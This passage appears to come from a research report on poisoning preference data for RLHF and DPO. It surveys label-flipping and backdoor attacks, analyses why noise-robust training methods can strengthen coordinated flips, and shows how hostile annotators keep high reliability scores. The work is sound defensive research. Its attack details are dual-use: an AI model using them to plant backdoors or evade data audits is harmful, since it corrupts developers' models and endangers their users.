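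*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies log-linear models, where flipping a preference label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a constant vector. This makes it possible to calculate a minimum number of flips for an attack. Let g be the gradient of the clean training loss at the model the attacker wants. Training on the altered data ends at that model only if the shifts from the flipped labels add up to −g. If features have length at most one, each flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so the attack needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. For example, if β is 0.1 and g has length 10, it needs at least 50. The gradient is a sum over all preference pairs, so for a fixed target, both its length and the minimum number of flips grow roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset.

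Yang and colleagues tested their attack on pairs drawn from Reddit votes. In one test, they created the attacker's target by flipping the labels on 7 of 50 pairs, so they knew that a solution existed. The attack found all 7 flips, and the retrained model ended up about 19 times closer to the target than to the cleanly trained model. This shows that an attacker can efficiently find a small set of flips when one exists, but not how many flips a useful goal, such as promoting a product, would take.

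### Planted pairs that promote a name

An attacker who can add whole records also controls the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) planted pairs that favoured answers praising or criticising a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 pairs to a 44,000-pair portion of HH-RLHF (4.6%).

They then trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model with best-of-N, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on those answers. An attack counted as a success if the model mentioned the name in the intended tone increasingly often and in at least 10% of its top-ranked answers. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 praise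 attacks, the name appeared favourably in answers to at least 95% of test prompts.

These attacks also had no trigger, yet they needed far less data than the attempt to make Mistral harmful. This is probably because the honest pairs seldom mentioned the chosen name, so few labels contradicted the planted ones. An attack this successful would be hard to hide, however, because users would soon notice a chatbot that brings up Coca Cola in nearly every answer.

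### Why the full pipeline resisted better than the reward model

Rando and Tramèr measured their "SUDO" backdoor first in the reward model and then in the language model trained with it. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 pairs from HH-RLHF. The clean 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 pairs, lowered this share to 43% for triggered pairs, and poisoning 5% lowered it to 28%.

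Backdooring the language model took much more poisoned data. When Rando and Tramèr trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the backdoor appeared only once they had poisoned 5% of the data, about 2,100 pairs. Poisoning 3% was enough if PPO went through the data twice, or if the attack targeted a single topic, such as murder. Two passes at 3% still gave a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, so they suggest that the poisoned share matters more than how often the model trains on poisoned prompts.

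Rando and Tramèr conjecture that RLHF resists deliberate errors because it tolerates label noise. It must tolerate a good deal of noise, since it works even though annotators often disagree. If the conjecture is right, methods that increase tolerance of noise should also make attacks harder. The tenfold gap between the two thresholds is the best evidence for this optimistic view, but Rando and Tramèr did not test the explanation, for example by varying the amount of ordinary noise.

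The explanation also fits poorly with where the resistance appeared. The reward model is the part that learns from the labels, and 0.5% poisoning was enough to corrupt it. Rando and Tramèr point to another obstacle, which is that the attacker cannot write the model's answers during reinforcement learning. PPO can reward a harmful answer only if the model produces one, and a model that has learned to be harmless rarely does. Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their attack worked in every case where the model mentioned the chosen name in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning began.

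*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoning the preference pairs, the examples used earlier for supervised fine-tuning, or both, on Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning only the preference pairs failed to produce a meaningful backdoor after PPO, even at a 5% poisoning rate. Poisoning only the fine-tuning examples did plant a backdoor, but clean PPO training then suppressed it almost completely. Poisoning both stages produced a working backdoor. In the main PPO experiments, the fine-tuning part of the attack poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%).

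Rando and Tramèr had also put their poisoned data into supervised fine-tuning, for simplicity, although they report that the attack works without this step. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that this early exposure can matter a lot. Their results also make noise tolerance a less likely explanation, because the preference labels were equally wrong whether the attack failed or succeeded. The failed and successful attacks differed in whether the model had already learned to give harmful answers in response to the trigger.

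Later training does not always suppress a planted behaviour. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors that researchers planted in less than 1% of a fine-tuning set of knowledge questions, maths problems and database queries. The backdoors were almost inactive until harmless reinforcement learning strengthened them.

### Is DPO easier to poison?

Pathmanathan and colleagues report that poisoning only 0.5% of the data is enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, compared with at least 4% for RLHF with PPO. The comparison is not entirely direct, because to reach 0.5% they first trained a model on clean data and then flipped the labels of the pairs with the largest margins. In the log-linear model, flipping these pairs pushes hardest against what was learned in training.

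The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for a Llama 2 7B model's answers to triggered prompts after five training passes over the data.

| Share poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of pairs chosen by margin was as effective as poisoning 4% chosen at random. With random flips, DPO needed about as much poison as Rando and Tramèr's PPO pipeline. Rando and Tramèr did not get the same advantage from selecting pairs. When they poisoned the 0.5% of pairs with the most harmful answers, the reward model still preferred the safer answer in 49% of triggered tests, compared with 43% after random poisoning.

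Choosing pairs by margin also requires access to the model under attack or a close substitute. Pathmanathan and colleagues found almost no overlap between the most influential pairs for Llama 2 and those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top half-percent. An ordinary annotator sees only a small part of the dataset and does not know which model the developer will train, so they are closer to an attacker who chooses pairs at random.

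Newer results show lower thresholds for both methods. When Sanderson and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 model with DPO, randomly flipping 2% of the preference data gave the backdoor a 100% success rate. Flipping 1% came close when they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22 examples.

*GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attacks on both DPO and PPO. At a 1% poisoning rate, Gemma-2B gave harmful answers to 67.5% of violent requests containing "SUDO" after DPO and 62.5% after PPO. It did so for about 23% of ordinary prompts in both cases. DPO was somewhat more vulnerable, but the difference was far less than eightfold. The attack targeted only violent requests and also poisoned supervised fine-tuning, which may explain why 1% was enough for PPO here, but the result still means that a developer cannot treat 5% as a safe limit.

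### What else changes the threshold

The same share of poisoned data can have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the model and the target. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that models would mention a chosen company or political subject whenever a trigger appeared. Averaged over four such targets, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by 6.

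The choice of trigger made an equally large difference. Replacing the ordinary question "What do you think?" with "SUDO" increased the rise in Tesla mentions from 6 points to 97. Triggers that did not fit the surrounding text tended to work best, although a reviewer would also find them easier to spot.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, mentions rose by an average of 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger of two Yi models was more resistant. In a second attack, which poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback to make triggered answers worse, Qwen-2.5 models became more vulnerable with each increase in size.

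Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%. The logarithm of how often the chosen subject appeared rose roughly linearly with that share. Their formula implies small effects at small shares, although they conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. For Tesla mentions in Llama-3-8B, the formula gives a rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% with 0.1% poison, and 4.5% with 3%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about four, so most of the increase comes at the higher shares.

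A model can also learn the poisoned labels without acting on them reliably. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs for two models on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. Both models learned to favour the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

### Triggers that work in new wording

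Cues that never appeared in training can also trigger a backdoor. In another test, Fu and colleagues added the year 2022 or 2023 to clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 to poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned years. The score was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which were not used in training. Blocking only the triggers found in the data would therefore have left much of the backdoor in place.

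Dutta and colleagues designed their attack to spread in this way. An angry tone triggers the backdoor when it accompanies a violent request. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry messages and chose a varied, representative set to plant. With 1% of the data poisoned using 100 different messages, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 69% of violent requests that contained a message from training and 72% of those that contained a new message. The rate was also 72% when the anger concerned topics absent from training. A model poisoned with "SUDO" instead gave harmful answers to 48% of requests with new angry messages. Both models gave harmful answers to about 24% of ordinary prompts.

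This kind of trigger lacks the obvious clue in Rando and Tramèr's poisoned prompts, which all ended in the same odd word. Each of these messages appears only a few times and looks like something a real user might write.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data strengthened an attack, even though it lowered the poisoned share. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can pick up a trait from another copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data.

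Another copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for prompts that didn't mention Michael. A model trained on the combined set answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training on the original lists alone did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

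Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always occur together, so training can link the German to either. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples have a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0 and does not increase the strength.

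The experiments matched this account. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instruction data or removed the names. With 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for the model to start learning the backdoor. A milder version of the effect appeared with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each under an instruction that asked for this. After training on only these examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. The figure was 15.7% when these examples made up a fifth of the data and clean examples made up the rest.

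These were supervised fine-tuning experiments on small models, so the effect may not carry over to preference pairs. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's threshold as a case where clean data weakens a poison. But Rando and Tramèr kept the dataset size fixed, so lowering the poisoned share also lowered the number of poisoned pairs. Their result therefore can't show whether the poison weakened because clean data diluted it or because there were too few poisoned pairs.

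Preference datasets contain the kind of clean data that strengthened these backdoors, namely many examples with the same format and similar requests but no trigger. If clean data has the same effect there, a noise-tolerant method that corrects ordinary mistakes in the clean pairs could make them differ more clearly from the poisoned pairs, and so make the trigger easier to learn.

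## When do coordinated wrong labels earn high confidence?

Methods that check labels against the model's own predictions need correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among similar pairs. The calculations below apply the published formulas to groups where an attacker has made wrong labels the majority. Calculations not credited to a paper are original to this report.

### A group with a flipped majority

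Take a group of pairs so similar that the model makes the same prediction for all of them. One answer in each pair is truly better, but a share q of the labels names the other one. Let p be the probability the model gives to the worse answer. The average DPO loss on the group is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so a model that can fit the group freely reproduces the split in the labels.

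rDPO with an assumed flip rate e subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. Collecting the terms in log p and log(1 − p) gives the same expression as before, with q replaced by

q′ = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e is 0.3. If 45% of the group's labels are wrong, the fitted probability of the worse answer is 0.375, an improvement on DPO's 0.45. If 60% are wrong, it is 0.75, which is worse than DPO's 0.6. At 80% the formula gives 1.25, which cannot be a probability. Whenever the share of wrong labels, q, exceeds 1 − e, here 70%, the loss has no minimum and the preference for the worse answer grows as long as training continues. The theory of Chowdhury and colleagues assumes bounded parameters, which would stop the growth, but only once the wrong preference was as strong as the bound allowed.

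The correction raises confidence in wrong labels when they make up more than half of a group's labels, because q′ − ½ = (q − ½)/(1 − 2e). It multiplies the distance from an even split, by 2.5 in this example, whichever side has the majority. An attacker can flip fewer than half the labels across the dataset, as Chowdhury and colleagues require, and still flip more than half within one group.

RE-PO gives a similar result. If an annotator's reliability η stays fixed, the method assigns probability ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p) to a label for the worse answer. At the best fit, this probability equals q, which gives the rDPO formula with e = 1 − η. With a reliability of 0.9 and 80% of labels flipped, 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.8, so p = 0.875.

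The flipped labels now have a margin of log 7, or about 1.95, and the honest ones have a margin of −1.95. Adding the log-odds of the reliability, about 2.2, gives a reliability weight of 0.98 for each flipped label and 0.56 for each honest one. An auditor who checked the lowest-weighted labels in this group first would find only honest ones.

Updating the reliability doesn't correct this if the method treats all the labels as one annotator's. The average weight in the group is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 0.90, which is the reliability the method started with. Starting from 0.85 or 0.95 would also return the starting value, so the group's average weight can't be used to detect a problem.

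### Why correction cannot help on both sides of one half

The same problem affects any method that uses only the labels in the group and treats them all alike. Let f(q) be the probability the method gives the worse answer when a fraction q of the labels are wrong. The method has no other information about which answer is worse, so swapping the two answers must swap their probabilities, which means f(1 − q) = 1 − f(q). If the method reduces DPO's error when 20% of labels are wrong, it must increase the error by the same amount when 80% are wrong.

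The table shows the probability each method would fit for the worse answer if it trained until its fit settled. The settings are the same as earlier: a flip rate of 0.3 for cDPO and rDPO, β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO, γ = 2 for Hölder-DPO, a reliability of 0.9 for RE-PO, and the language-model settings with a spread of 1 for RW-DPO. A value of 0 or 1 means the margin keeps growing in that direction.

| Method | 20% wrong | 45% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
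|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| cDPO | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1 |
| RE-PO | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Dr. DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RW-DPO | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 |

Only cDPO weakens a wrong majority, and it weakens correct majorities too. Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO strengthen majorities the most. With β′ = 1, Dr. DPO maximises the average of σ(m), which in this group is qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This is linear in p, so the maximum lies at one end, and a 60% majority of wrong labels produces the same certainty as a unanimous one. With β′ = 2, the effect is milder because Dr. DPO squares the odds, so 60% wrong labels give a probability of 0.69.

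RW-DPO leaves the label weights unchanged when 45% or 60% of labels are wrong, because the initial DPO run's margin against the minority labels is smaller than the cutoff. When 80% are wrong, that run gives the honest labels a margin of −1.39. The first update lowers their weight to 0.76 and leaves the flipped labels at 1. At that weight, even a model completely certain of the wrong answer assigns each honest label a probability of 24%. Ignoring the honest labels therefore adds so little to the loss that the next fit becomes more certain of the wrong answer without limit.

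Yang and colleagues make the same point in words about Dr. DPO. Giving less weight to high-loss pairs need not suppress poisoned labels, because a correct but difficult comparison can also have a high loss, and fitting the poisoned labels can make the clean pairs that oppose them harder to fit.

A method can break this symmetry only with evidence from outside the group, such as an annotator's record, what the model learned from other pairs, or a trusted set. The language model's earlier training helps less than it might seem, because DPO's margin measures change from the reference model. When training starts from that model, as it usually does, every margin begins at zero. Even a model that would almost never write a harmful answer therefore starts with no margin against a label that prefers one.

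### How a trigger creates the group

Wrong labels can be rare in a dataset and still be the majority on the prompts an attacker targets. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger word to 500 of 100,000 pairs and flips their labels, and the word also appears in 125 honest pairs. The attacker's labels are 0.5% of the data but 80% of the labels on prompts with the trigger. If no honest pair contains the word, the figure is 100%.

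The other 99,375 pairs cannot offset the attacker's labels if the model can distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones. If the margin in favour of the better answer is a on ordinary prompts and a + t on triggered ones, the ordinary pairs determine a, while t can take whatever value fits the triggered pairs. Adding another million ordinary pairs would leave the best-fitting value of a + t unchanged. To restore a correct majority, the data would need more than 500 honest pairs that contain the trigger.

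The amount of poisoned data still matters because training is limited. The model learns the value of t only from the triggered pairs, which appear in a small share of updates. Until it learns t, it applies its ordinary preferences to triggered prompts, so its predictions contradict the flipped labels. Noise-tolerant methods that discount contradicted labels can prolong this stage.

To estimate the delay, suppose the ordinary pairs have taught the model to favour the better answer by a margin of 2, every triggered label is flipped, and only t changes from then on. At the same learning rate, Dr. DPO needs about 3.5 times as many updates as DPO to bring the triggered margin back to zero, Hölder-DPO about 4 times as many, RE-PO about 1.5 times as many, and rDPO only half as many. These ratios depend on the scale of each loss, but under all of these methods the flipped labels keep moving the margin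 in the same direction. If training ends soon enough, the delay prevents the backdoor from forming. Otherwise, the margin crosses zero and the flipped labels begin to agree with the model's preference.

A topic can work like a trigger, as Coca Cola probably did for the planted pairs that praised it. An attacker doesn't even need a recognisable cue. Luo and colleagues describe a linear model in which a direction in the space of text features determines which answer is better. The attacker chooses a different direction and flips only the labels on which the two directions disagree. Wherever the clean labels followed the true direction, the recorded labels now follow the attacker's, which pulls DPO towards it. RW-DPO starts from that DPO fit and stays near it.

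If the features are spread evenly around a ball, two directions disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Flipping 10% of the labels is then enough to turn the learned direction by 18 degrees. The wrong labels make up every label in the region where the original and learned directions disagree, so the best-fitting model agrees with all of them.

### How a good record protects hostile labels

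A method that tracks who supplied each label can use evidence from outside the group. RE-PO builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 procedure for estimating observers' error rates. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks on methods of this kind, which treat workers who seldom stray far from the majority as probably reliable and give their answers more weight. Most of these algorithms assume that every worker is benign and that errors come from unavoidable randomness. The paper's attacks greatly increased the errors in the combined answers when a tenth of the workers were malicious.

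Attackers can also appear reliable by answering most questions honestly. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes adversaries who give reliable answers on some tasks to evade the reliability model and wrong answers on the tasks they want to influence. An annotator who plants a backdoor needs to lie only when the trigger is present.

Suppose such an annotator supplies 980 honest labels, with an average RE-PO weight of 0.97, and 20 hostile ones. Suppose too that the model strongly contradicts the hostile labels, giving each a weight of 0.1. The annotator's reliability is the average over all 1,000 labels:

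(980 × 0.97 + 20 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.953

The score would be 0.951 even if the hostile labels had weights of zero. The annotator could make 8% of the labels hostile before the score fell to 0.9, the starting value that Cao and colleagues used in their main experiments.

An annotator's reliability score matters most when the model favours neither answer. At a margin of zero, a label's weight equals its annotator's reliability, so if a hostile annotator has a reliability of 0.95, their next label on an unfamiliar kind of prompt gets a weight of 0.95. Cao and colleagues note that weights are close to reliabilities early in training, when predictions are near 50%. With a reliability of 0.95, a label's weight falls below one half only if the model contradicts the label by a margin of about 3. A weight of 0.1, as in the example, requires a margin of about 5.2.

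Because each batch moves RE-PO's score a tenth of the way, the last 20 batches containing an annotator's labels account for 88% of that annotator's score. If each batch contains one of the 1,000 labels, in random order, the chance that none of the 20 hostile labels is in those last 20 batches is about two in three. The final score alone could then show almost no trace of them.

Cao and colleagues found that most of the 227 annotators in MultiPref had scores close to 1, with a tail of much lower scores. The tail remained when they changed the starting reliability from 0.80 to 0.99. RE-PO can therefore single out annotators whose labels often conflict with the model, but an attacker who is honest 98% of the time would probably score high.

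Reputation also changes how many labels an attacker needs. Suppose the attackers in a group have reliability η_a, the honest annotators have reliability η_h, and both stay fixed. RE-PO settles on the attackers' answer when

q(2η_a − 1) > (1 − q)(2η_h − 1)

If the attackers score 0.95 and the honest annotators 0.80, the tipping point is 40% of the labels in the group. Annotator records can also defend against an attack. If the attackers score 0.60 and the honest annotators 0.90, the tipping point rises to 80%. This defense depends on the attackers having earned low scores elsewhere in the data, and it cannot work when a dataset doesn't identify its annotators.

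### What preference labels alone cannot settle

RW-DPO's likelihood, the part of its objective that measures fit to the labels, is the same for a correct model and its exact reverse. The other part, a penalty, adds a fixed amount for each label the model reverses and nothing for a label it fully trusts, so it favours the solution with fewer reversals. That is sensible when most labels in a dataset are correct. But if the model can treat 100 triggered pairs as a separate group, the penalty also favours fewer reversals within that group. With 80 of their labels flipped, the correct model must reverse 80 labels and the attacker's version only 20. At the settings Luo and colleagues use for recovering flips, each reversal adds about 1.03, so the penalty is about 83 for the correct model and 21 for the attacker's version.

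RE-PO has the same symmetry. Its expected share of labels, ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p), stays the same when p becomes 1 − p and η becomes 1 − η. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. By symmetry, if the model's probabilities were exactly reversed, the procedure would recover one minus the true reliability, so an annotator who is right 95% of the time would score 0.05.

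Cao and colleagues did not see RE-PO assign high confidence to wrong labels in this way in their experiments, which began with capable instruction-tuned models. But a good starting model doesn't rule it out, because an attack can make the model wrong during training, and only has to do so on triggered prompts. The model can remain right about everything else, which keeps the annotators' average scores close to normal.

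Even a perfect model could not identify every flip, because an honest choice of the worse answer produces the same label. If a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the error rate for detecting a flip from a single label with true margin d is therefore at least 1/(1 + exp|d|). Luo and colleagues add that estimating intermediate degrees of reliability for individual labels requires repeated annotations or further structure.

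Flipped labels are harder to identify when they are rare. If a share ε of labels has been flipped, a label that contradicts the true preference is more likely to be a flip than an honest choice only when ε is greater than 1/(1 + exp|d|), where d is the true margin. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the margin must exceed 5.3. At a margin of 3, only about 9% of the contradicting labels would be flips. That is still 18 times the rate in the whole dataset, so these labels are worth inspecting, although most would be honest choices. This calculation assumes that the auditor knows the true margins, but the trained model's margins are wrong in a group that an attacker controls.

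### When flips stand out

Scattered flips are much easier to find because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them. The next table shows how RE-PO treats a group as its share of wrong labels rises, with reliability again fixed at 0.9.

| Share of labels wrong | Fitted probability of worse answer | Weight of wrong labels | Weight of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
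| 20% | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 40% | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

At 15%, the weights clearly separate wrong labels from correct ones. The rows for 20% and 80% contain the same two weights, attached to opposite labels, so an auditor cannot tell the two cases apart from the weights alone. At 40%, the attack only partly succeeds because the flipped labels are outnumbered. They still move the model a long way, though, and their weight of 0.84 is well above that of the ordinary mistakes in the first row.

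Cao and colleagues give an example from real data of a label that RE-PO identified as suspect, with a weight of 0.037. The task was to give the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The answer labeled as preferred gave the right number followed by a long series of unrelated examples. The rejected answer gave the same number and one line of explanation. If the overall reliability was still near 0.9, the model must have favored the rejected answer by a margin of about 5.5. The model had evidently learned a preference that this label violated.

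Luo and colleagues tested the favourable case more systematically. In simulations with a linear model, they flipped 5% or 10% of the labels, choosing only pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. RW-DPO flagged 95% of these flips and only 0.8% of the clean labels, so 91% of its flags were correct. PLC-DPO flagged 99% of the flips but also 15% of the clean labels, so only 35% of its flags were correct. A much simpler method that discards suspicious comparisons did about as well as RW-DPO: it found 94% of the flips, and 95% of its flags were correct. Elaborate weighting may therefore be unnecessary when flips contradict a clear pattern.

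RW-DPO detected flipped labels much less reliably in a real language model than in the simulations, even when the flips were random. It flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the clean ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the model's margins, which separate flipped labels from clean ones less sharply. Low weights can therefore help identify labels to inspect, but a high weight is weak evidence that a label is honest.

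Coordinated flips end up with high weights only if the model can distinguish the prompts they target from similar honest ones, the flips outweigh the correct labels on the targeted prompts, and training continues long enough for the model to learn the difference. An attacker who tries to make a model harmful on every prompt usually fails the second condition, because honest safety labels outnumber the hostile ones. A backdoor with a rare trigger meets that condition easily, so its main obstacle is the length of training.

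Because of that third condition, the same hostile label can look suspicious at one point in training and reliable at another. Under RE-PO with a reliability of 0.9, the label's weight starts at 0.90, when the margin is zero. It falls to 0.55 if ordinary training moves the margin to −2, and rises to 0.99 if the model later learns the trigger and the margin reaches +2. A developer who saves only the final weights would miss the earlier drop.

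## What happened when noise-tolerant methods faced a targeted attack?

In the most direct test of this question, Yang and colleagues trained a small model on one dataset with plain DPO and four robust methods, including rDPO and Dr. DPO. They varied which labels were wrong. rDPO did best when the errors were random and worst when an attacker had chosen them.

### How the test worked

The data came from Stanford Human Preferences, a public collection of pairs of Reddit replies. Yang and colleagues used 160,000 pairs for training and 40,000 for testing. An embedding model, frozen during training, converted each post and reply into a list of 384 numbers. The policy has one weight per number and scores a reply by its weighted sum. It assigns probabilities to existing replies but can't write text. Because the policy is log-linear, each flip shifts the gradient by the constant vector βv.

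Each corrupted dataset had 48,000 wrong labels, or 30% of the total. In the random condition, Yang and colleagues flipped labels at random and repeated the test ten times. In the largest-impact condition, they flipped the pairs with the longest vectors v, whose flips shift the gradient most. In the targeted condition, they used their earlier attack, in which the shifts from the flips must add up to the total needed to reach a chosen policy. A greedy algorithm picked one pair at a time, choosing the one whose vector best aligned with the remaining shift.

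The attacker's target was the policy that plain DPO would learn in this model if someone reversed every label. That policy is the clean-trained policy reflected through the reference policy, which was the starting point for every run. After 48,000 label flips, the remaining gap to the target was 9.4% of the required shift.

To score the results, Yang and colleagues measured how far each trained policy was from the one that plain DPO learned on clean labels. They took 5,000 held-out posts and gave each a list of 100 replies, made up of the original two and 98 others from the dataset. If the clean-trained policy gives reply y the probability π\*(y) and the policy under test gives it π(y), the Kullback-Leibler divergence for that post is

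D = Σ π\*(y) log(π\*(y)/π(y))

The sum runs over the 100 replies, and the reported figure is the average over all posts. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. At a divergence of 0.04, the clean-trained policy gives the replies it is more likely to produce about 1.04 times the probability that the other policy gives them, on a geometric average. At 1.08, the ratio is about 2.9. Any departure from clean DPO counts as an error, even a harmless one, because the measure doesn't assess the quality of the replies.

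### The ranking under random flips did not hold

| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Largest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Yang and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate in every condition. Its divergence was three quarters lower than DPO's under random flips but nearly four times DPO's under the targeted attack. A developer who chose a method by testing it on random flips would have picked rDPO, which did worst under the attack, although the gap between it and Dr. DPO there is too small to matter. Dr. DPO, with β′ set to 1, did worse than plain DPO in all three corrupted conditions.

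The attack algorithm chose flips to mislead plain DPO, without accounting for rDPO or Dr. DPO, but the flips misled these noise-tolerant methods more. Distances between the policies' weights show the same pattern. Plain DPO ended 30.7 units from the clean-trained policy, while rDPO and Dr. DPO ended 54 to 58 units away, further than the attacker's target, which was 40.3 units away.

Yang and colleagues attribute rDPO's failure to its assumption that flips are independent and equally likely for every pair, which a chosen set of flips violates. The constant-shift property makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Let V be the sum of the vectors v over all pairs, and S the sum over the flipped pairs only. Compared with training on clean labels, the wrong labels change DPO's total gradient by βS. They change rDPO's by

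β(S − εV)/(1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the flip rate the developer assumes. Random flips at that rate make S roughly equal to εV, so the error almost vanishes. In effect, rDPO subtracts the shift that random flips would have caused and magnifies the remainder, by a factor of 2.5 when ε is 0.3.

Plain DPO learns the reversed policy only if S equals V, the shift from flipping all 160,000 labels. The attacker brought S within 9.4% of V by flipping 30% of the labels. This was possible because real preferences conflict, so many of the vectors in V cancel out, and an attacker can flip the labels whose vectors don't. When S equals V, rDPO's error is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 times DPO's. Although only 30% of the labels were wrong, they had the combined effect of a majority on the gradient, and rDPO's correction works against the developer when the majority of labels are wrong.

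They suggest that Dr. DPO's result arose because poisoned labels can be easier to fit than clean ones. This is plausible, since labels that all push in one direction are easier to fit together than labels that conflict. But the comparison measures only how far the policy moved, not which pairs received high weights, so it doesn't confirm the explanation.

### What steady results cost

WDPO and KLDPO had divergences of about 0.1 whether or not anyone had tampered with the labels. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced both methods to address a different problem, which is that preferences in deployment may differ from those in the training data. Both methods therefore optimize for the worst case among datasets similar to the training data.

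Yang and colleagues used simplified versions of both. Their KLDPO multiplies each pair's loss by

exp((loss − average loss)/0.05)

with a maximum of 10. A pair whose loss is 0.1 above average gets a weight of 7.4, and one whose loss is 0.1 below average gets 0.14. The labels that the model contradicts therefore count most, which is the reverse of what most noise-tolerant methods do. WDPO adds a penalty for losses that would change sharply if the text features changed slightly. In a log-linear model, this penalty is proportional to

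σ(−m)² ‖θ − θ_ref‖²

where m is the margin, θ holds the policy's weights and θ_ref the reference policy's. It grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, and it is larger for pairs whose labels the model contradicts.

Both methods did much better than plain DPO under the two deliberate attacks. But even with clean labels, their divergence from the clean-trained policy was more than twice that of plain DPO trained with 30% of its labels flipped at random. A developer who expected only ordinary mistakes would have stayed closer to that policy by using plain DPO.

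A method that ignored the labels would also give the same result in every condition, so this steadiness needs careful interpretation. Staying near the reference policy seems to explain much of it. As a simple control, Yang and colleagues added only a penalty on the squared distance from that policy to plain DPO. The divergence was then 0.069 with clean labels, 0.087 with random flips, 0.109 with largest-impact flips and 0.130 with targeted flips. The penalty removed more than half of the targeted attack's effect. The paper's own trimming defences, combined with the same penalty, did slightly better.

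### How far the comparison reaches

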